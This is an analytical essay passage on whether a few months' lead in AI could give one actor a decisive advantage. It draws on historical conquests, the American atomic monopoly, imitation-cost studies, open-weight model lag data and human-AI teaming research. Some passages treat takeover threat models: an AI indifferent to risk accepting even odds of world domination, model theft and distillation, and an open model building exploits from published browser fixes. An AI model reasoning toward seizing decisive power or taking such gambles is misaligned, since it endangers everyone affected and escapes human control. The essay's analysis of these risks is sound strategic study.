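Another reader of the talk compares conquest to an epidemic. Once an invader gains more from each victory than it loses, how far it gets depends mostly on how much there is to conquer and less on its original advantage. This is the same idea as Yudkowsky's k above 1, applied to allies instead of neutrons. But conquest had limits, and a commenter there estimates that large premodern empires rarely grew beyond about 60 million people. The Mongol empire reached about 110 million and split within a generation.

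The conquests are poor evidence about intelligence, because the Spaniards had the same kind of brain as the people they defeated. Their advantages were better technology, more experience of conquering strangers, and luck. Pizarro couldn't read, but he knew that Cortés had taken an emperor hostage, and he did the same. Kokotajlo mentions perhaps a dozen other expeditions that wandered around the Americas, found little and starved, as Cortés and Pizarro nearly did. An AI system might get from intelligence, or from reading history, what the Spaniards got from experience, but we can't tell from these cases whether it would.

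### Four years with the only atomic bomb

The United States tested the first atomic bomb on 16 July 1945, and the Soviet Union tested its first on 29 August 1949. In the four years between, only the United States had the most destructive weapon ever built. Yet communist governments took power across eastern Europe, and Soviet forces blockaded West Berlin for almost a year.

In the KatjaGrace discussion, the commenter JoshuaFox thought that the United States might have been able to dominate the world by attacking Soviet cities with its first few atomic bombs and quickly building more while the Soviet Union was off balance. Lumifer doubted this because the Soviet Union had already recovered from losing much of its territory, army and manufacturing to Germany in 1941 and 1942. It also had a good air force, and the bombs had to be delivered by plane. Lumifer guessed that Stalin would have responded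 by overrunning the rest of Europe.

The size of the American stockpile supports Lumifer's argument. The United States had nine bombs in mid-1946, 13 a year later and 50 in mid-1948. The military stored them in parts, and 39 people needed more than two days to assemble one. In May 1949, a committee of American officers under Hubert Harmon estimated that an attack with 133 bombs on 70 Soviet cities would kill about 2.7 million people and reduce Soviet industrial capacity by 30 to 40 percent, but would not make the Soviet Union surrender. In wartime, the United States would have built more than four bombs a year, so JoshuaFox could still be right about a longer war.

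Larks, a third commenter, distinguished being able to dominate the world from being willing to try. The American government would probably have refused to launch an attack with a 50 percent chance of world domination and a 50 percent chance of destruction, but an AI with no aversion to risk might accept those odds. KatjaGrace added that even if the United States could have dominated the world, a small group within the country would have found it hard to do so. An AI company faces the same difficulty if its government can take over its data centres.

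Wu (2022), in the student dissertation *Possibilities and Implications of the Multi-AI Competition*, argues more generally that a rival can resist the leader without matching it, and that building enough capability to resist usually takes less time than building enough to dominate. Wu also points out that a breakthrough can take years to turn into power. German chemists discovered nuclear fission in 1938, and the first bomb exploded more than six years later. Competitors can use that time to work from the same published science.

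The nuclear case is more a test of technology and organisation than of intelligence. The American project employed about 130,000 people at its peak, and most of the work was producing uranium and plutonium. Soviet physicists were not noticeably worse thinkers than American ones, but they started their large programme later, in a country that the war had devastated. A much more intelligent American team might have found a cheaper way to make plutonium, in which case the stockpile of 1946 would have been larger and the threat more serious, but nobody can tell from this history how much cheaper it could have been.

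### How followers catch up

The Soviet atomic bomb project used most of the ways a follower can learn from a leader. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who worked at Los Alamos, gave Soviet intelligence the design of the plutonium bomb, and the first Soviet bomb was close to a copy. In August 1945, the American government published the Smyth Report, which outlined how the American project had made its materials. After the war, German specialists moved to the Soviet Union, some under duress, and worked on uranium.

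Historians commonly estimate that spying saved the Soviet Union a year or two in building an atomic bomb, though the country still had to find uranium and build reactors. American leaders overestimated their lead. Weeks before the first Soviet test in August 1949, the Central Intelligence Agency thought mid-1953 was the most probable date for it.

The standard evidence for ordinary products comes from the economist Edwin Mansfield. *Imitation Costs and Patents* (1981), which he wrote with Mark Schwartz and Samuel Wagner, examined 48 new products from American chemical, drug, electronics and machinery firms. Imitating a product cost about 65 percent as much as developing it and took about 70 percent as long. Competitors imitated about 60 percent of the successful patented products within four years. Mansfield's later survey of 100 firms, *How Rapidly Does New Industrial Technology Leak Out?*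 (1985), found that rivals usually learned of a decision to develop a new product within 12 to 18 months, and usually learned the details of how a finished product worked within about a year.

If a leader spends five years and $100 million on a product, an average imitator needs three and a half years and $65 million. If the imitator waits for the finished product, the leader has the market to itself for three and a half years. If the imitator hears of the project after 18 months and can start at once, both products come out at the same time. Individual cases vary widely, though. In about one in seven, imitation cost at least as much as the original work, often because the leader had know-how from related products that its rivals lacked. Such know-how protects a leader better than a secret does, because rivals can't gain years of practice by spying.

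A trained AI model is a file, which makes it unusually easy to copy, though a thief still needs computers to run it and people who can improve it. *Against racing to AGI* describes five levels of security, of which only the highest would withstand a priority operation by a well-resourced state. Most observers place AI companies at level two or three, and moving up would take much longer than a few months. Distillation is a slower method that looks legal, in which a follower pays for ordinary access to a model and trains its own on the answers.

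Published work also helps followers. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports a test in which the Chinese model GLM-5.3 read security fixes that the makers of the Firefox browser had published but not yet delivered to users. The model worked out what each fix repaired and built working attacks on six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. Others had already done the hard work of finding the flaws, and the model could reuse most of that work by reading the published fixes.

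### How long the lag is now

The best measure of how far followers lag in AI is the gap between open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and closed models. Epoch AI found that from January to May 2026, the best open-weight models were on average four months behind the best closed models on its capabilities index, which combines many benchmarks. The average lag was three months from January 2023 to October 2025.

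The four-month figure is generous to the followers, because Epoch AI's method counts an open model as caught up once the older closed model isn't significantly better. If the open model must have the higher estimated score, the lag grows to six months. The average gap of 8 points implies a similar lag of about seven months, since Epoch AI estimates that the best score rises by 14 points a year.

Even that may be too low, because companies sometimes hold back their best models, and open models tend to do worse on private tests, which nobody can train for. *How far behind are open models* estimates that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two. But private testers run open models on outside services, and some of this difference may come from those services running the models badly.

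In computer security, Epoch put the lag at six to seven months in October 2026. AISI estimated four to seven months, down from the six to ten it had found in earlier internal tests. But CAISI, the American government's AI testing centre, judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models, even though it was probably the best open model for computer security at its release. A model can therefore be only a few months behind and still be much less capable.

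The followers manage this with far less computing power. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing in 2025 as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. Zhipu AI, now called Z.ai, makes the GLM models, so a company with less than a tenth of a leader's computing budget is roughly half a year behind the best models in security. This is strong evidence that following is much cheaper than leading, but it doesn't show how much of the catching up comes from copying and how much from the company's own good research.

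All these figures measure how long ago the leader was at the follower's present level. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 distinguishes this from the time the follower will need to reach the leader's present level. The two are equal only if the follower improves as fast as the leader did. If it improves half as fast, a four-month lag takes eight months to make up, and the leader moves further ahead in the meantime.

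### Whether a few months could decide

If no single step in capability is decisive, as *Against racing to AGI* suggests, a leader has to be many steps ahead to gain a decisive advantage. The paper gives two reasons, besides theft and distillation, why such a lead is hard to get or use. First, military strength depends largely on having many weapons, such as drones, and robotics may advance too slowly for a leader to manufacture them quickly. Second, a rival that expects to fall hopelessly behind has a strong incentive to sabotage or bomb the leader's data centres before the lead becomes decisive. The paper concedes that AI that improves its own algorithms might produce larger leads.

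Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, thinks this will happen. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* quotes his claim that after a rapid intelligence explosion a lead of "mere months could be decisive", because AI could go from roughly human to substantially superhuman in that time. *Summary of Situational Awareness*, which condenses his book-length essay, puts vastly superhuman AI about a year after AGI. Lawfare reported in 2024 that he was raising millions of dollars for an investment fund based on this view, so he has a financial interest in people believing it.

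The disagreement is mostly about how fast AI capability grows. Suppose two companies have equal resources and one is four months behind. If capability doubles every 12 months, the leader is ahead by a factor of 2^(4/12), or about 1.26. If it doubles every month, the factor is 2^4, or 16. The chances below come from the contest formula in which capability multiplies effort.

| | Doubling every 12 months | Doubling every month |
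|---|---|---|
| Leader's capability compared with the follower's | 1.26 times | 16 times |
| Resources the follower needs to draw level | 1.26 times the leader's | 16 times the leader's |
| Leader's chance of winning at r = 1 | 56% | 94% |
| Leader's chance of winning at r = 4 | 72% | 99.998% |

The same four-month lead gives only a small edge in the first case, because a rich follower can easily add the 26 percent more resources needed to offset it. In the second case the follower would need 16 times as much, which even a rich one can rarely obtain, so the lead is close to a decisive advantage.

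The gap would open over four months. Suppose both companies start in the slow case, and progress speeds up to monthly doubling once an AI is good enough to take over research. The leader reaches that point first and doubles its capability four times before the follower gets there. The leader then stays 16 times as capable for as long as both keep doubling monthly. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* describes a gap that keeps growing faster, which requires the doubling time to keep shrinking. If the leader instead runs into a limit, the follower reaches it four months later and the gap closes.

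Theft has a much larger effect in the fast case. If the follower steals a model and cuts its lag from four months to two, the leader's advantage falls from a factor of 16 to a factor of 4. In the slow case, the same theft reduces the advantage only from 1.26 to 1.12.

The effect of a 16-fold advantage also depends on the work. If the leader thinks 16 times as fast, four months of its work in a field that requires only thought would take the rival 64 months. In a project where thinking is half the work, the bottleneck formula gives a speedup of 1.88, so four months of the leader's work would take the rival about seven and a half. A leader could therefore be five years ahead in finding software flaws but only a few months ahead in building missiles.

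Present progress is between the two cases. During 2025, METR's time horizons for Claude models doubled about every four months. By this measure, a leader four months ahead has AI that can do tasks about twice as long. A modest general lead like this can be decisive on a task that the leader's model can do and the follower's cannot, as the jump from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra on AISI's Zero Energy range showed. A follower a few months behind would lose on that task every time until it caught up.

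In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) name two conditions that superintelligence must meet to give one state a decisive military advantage over others. First, it must cause an extremely rapid or sudden leap in military capability, since otherwise other states could keep up with projects of their own. Second, it must undermine existing deterrents, above all a nuclear power's ability to retaliate. The second condition is harder to meet now than in 1945, when no rival of the United States had nuclear weapons.

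Katzke and Futerman add that if states can see that a project will bring such an advantage, they can threaten or attack it first. They would have plenty of warning if the leap took years and less if it took months, but even then a project of this size needs large data centres, which are difficult to hide. Aschenbrenner's claim is therefore strongest for fields such as computer security, where progress is fast, the work is mostly thinking and the rival may not notice in time. It is much weaker for a contest between nuclear powers.

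### People working with AI

A follower might also try to make up for weaker AI with human judgement. The usual example is freestyle chess, in which players may consult any computer during the game. In 2005, two American amateurs with three ordinary computers won an online freestyle tournament against grandmasters who also had computer help. Their skill lay in managing the programs and deciding which to trust.

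*Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone* compares the moves from eight such events between 2005 and 2008 with those of programs playing alone in the same years. A stronger program from 2013 evaluated both sets of moves. Freestyle teams supplied half of the performances but 85 of the 100 that matched this program's choices most often. In a ranking by size of error, the teams took slightly less than half of the top places. Many of the programs' games had longer time limits, which helped the programs. Still, error size is the measure most closely tied to winning, and it suggests that people added less to the best programs than the tournament results imply.

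The advantage of pairing a person with a program probably faded within a few years. Stockfish's easy win over Naroditsky and Rybka in 2014 fits this. In correspondence chess, where players have days for each move and may use programs, top players now draw almost all their games. The programs make so few mistakes that a person can hardly improve on them.

A person who corrects an AI's answers can begin to lower its score as the AI becomes more accurate. Suppose an AI answers 60 of 100 questions correctly. A person who corrects half of its 40 errors and wrongly changes 5 percent of its right answers raises the score to 77. If the AI answers 99 correctly, the same person has only one error to find and spoils about five right answers. The score then falls to between 94 and 95, even though the person's judgement is no worse.

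In *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone (2024) pooled 106 experiments and found that people working with AI did better on average than people alone, but worse than the better of the two working alone. Combining them tended to improve results when people were better than the AI at the task, and to worsen them when the AI was better. Combinations also did better at creating content than at making decisions. The experiments date from 2020 to 2023, and AI has since improved, so people now make the result worse on more tasks.

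Much of an AI model's capability can be lost when people use it. In a trial reported in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Ethan Goh and colleagues (2024) gave 50 doctors written cases to diagnose. Doctors with GPT-4 scored 76 percent and doctors with only the usual reference works scored 74 percent, while GPT-4 alone scored about 92 percent. The researchers had written careful instructions for the model, so some of the difference may come from the doctors' inexperience in using it. The written cases were also tidier than those doctors see in practice.

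People still contribute where their strengths and weaknesses differ from the AI's, or where someone has to define the task, as in the hacking contests and in Alpöge's work with Claude. But the leader can hire good people too, so a follower can't rely on human judgement to close the gap unless its own people are better or the leader uses its people poorly.
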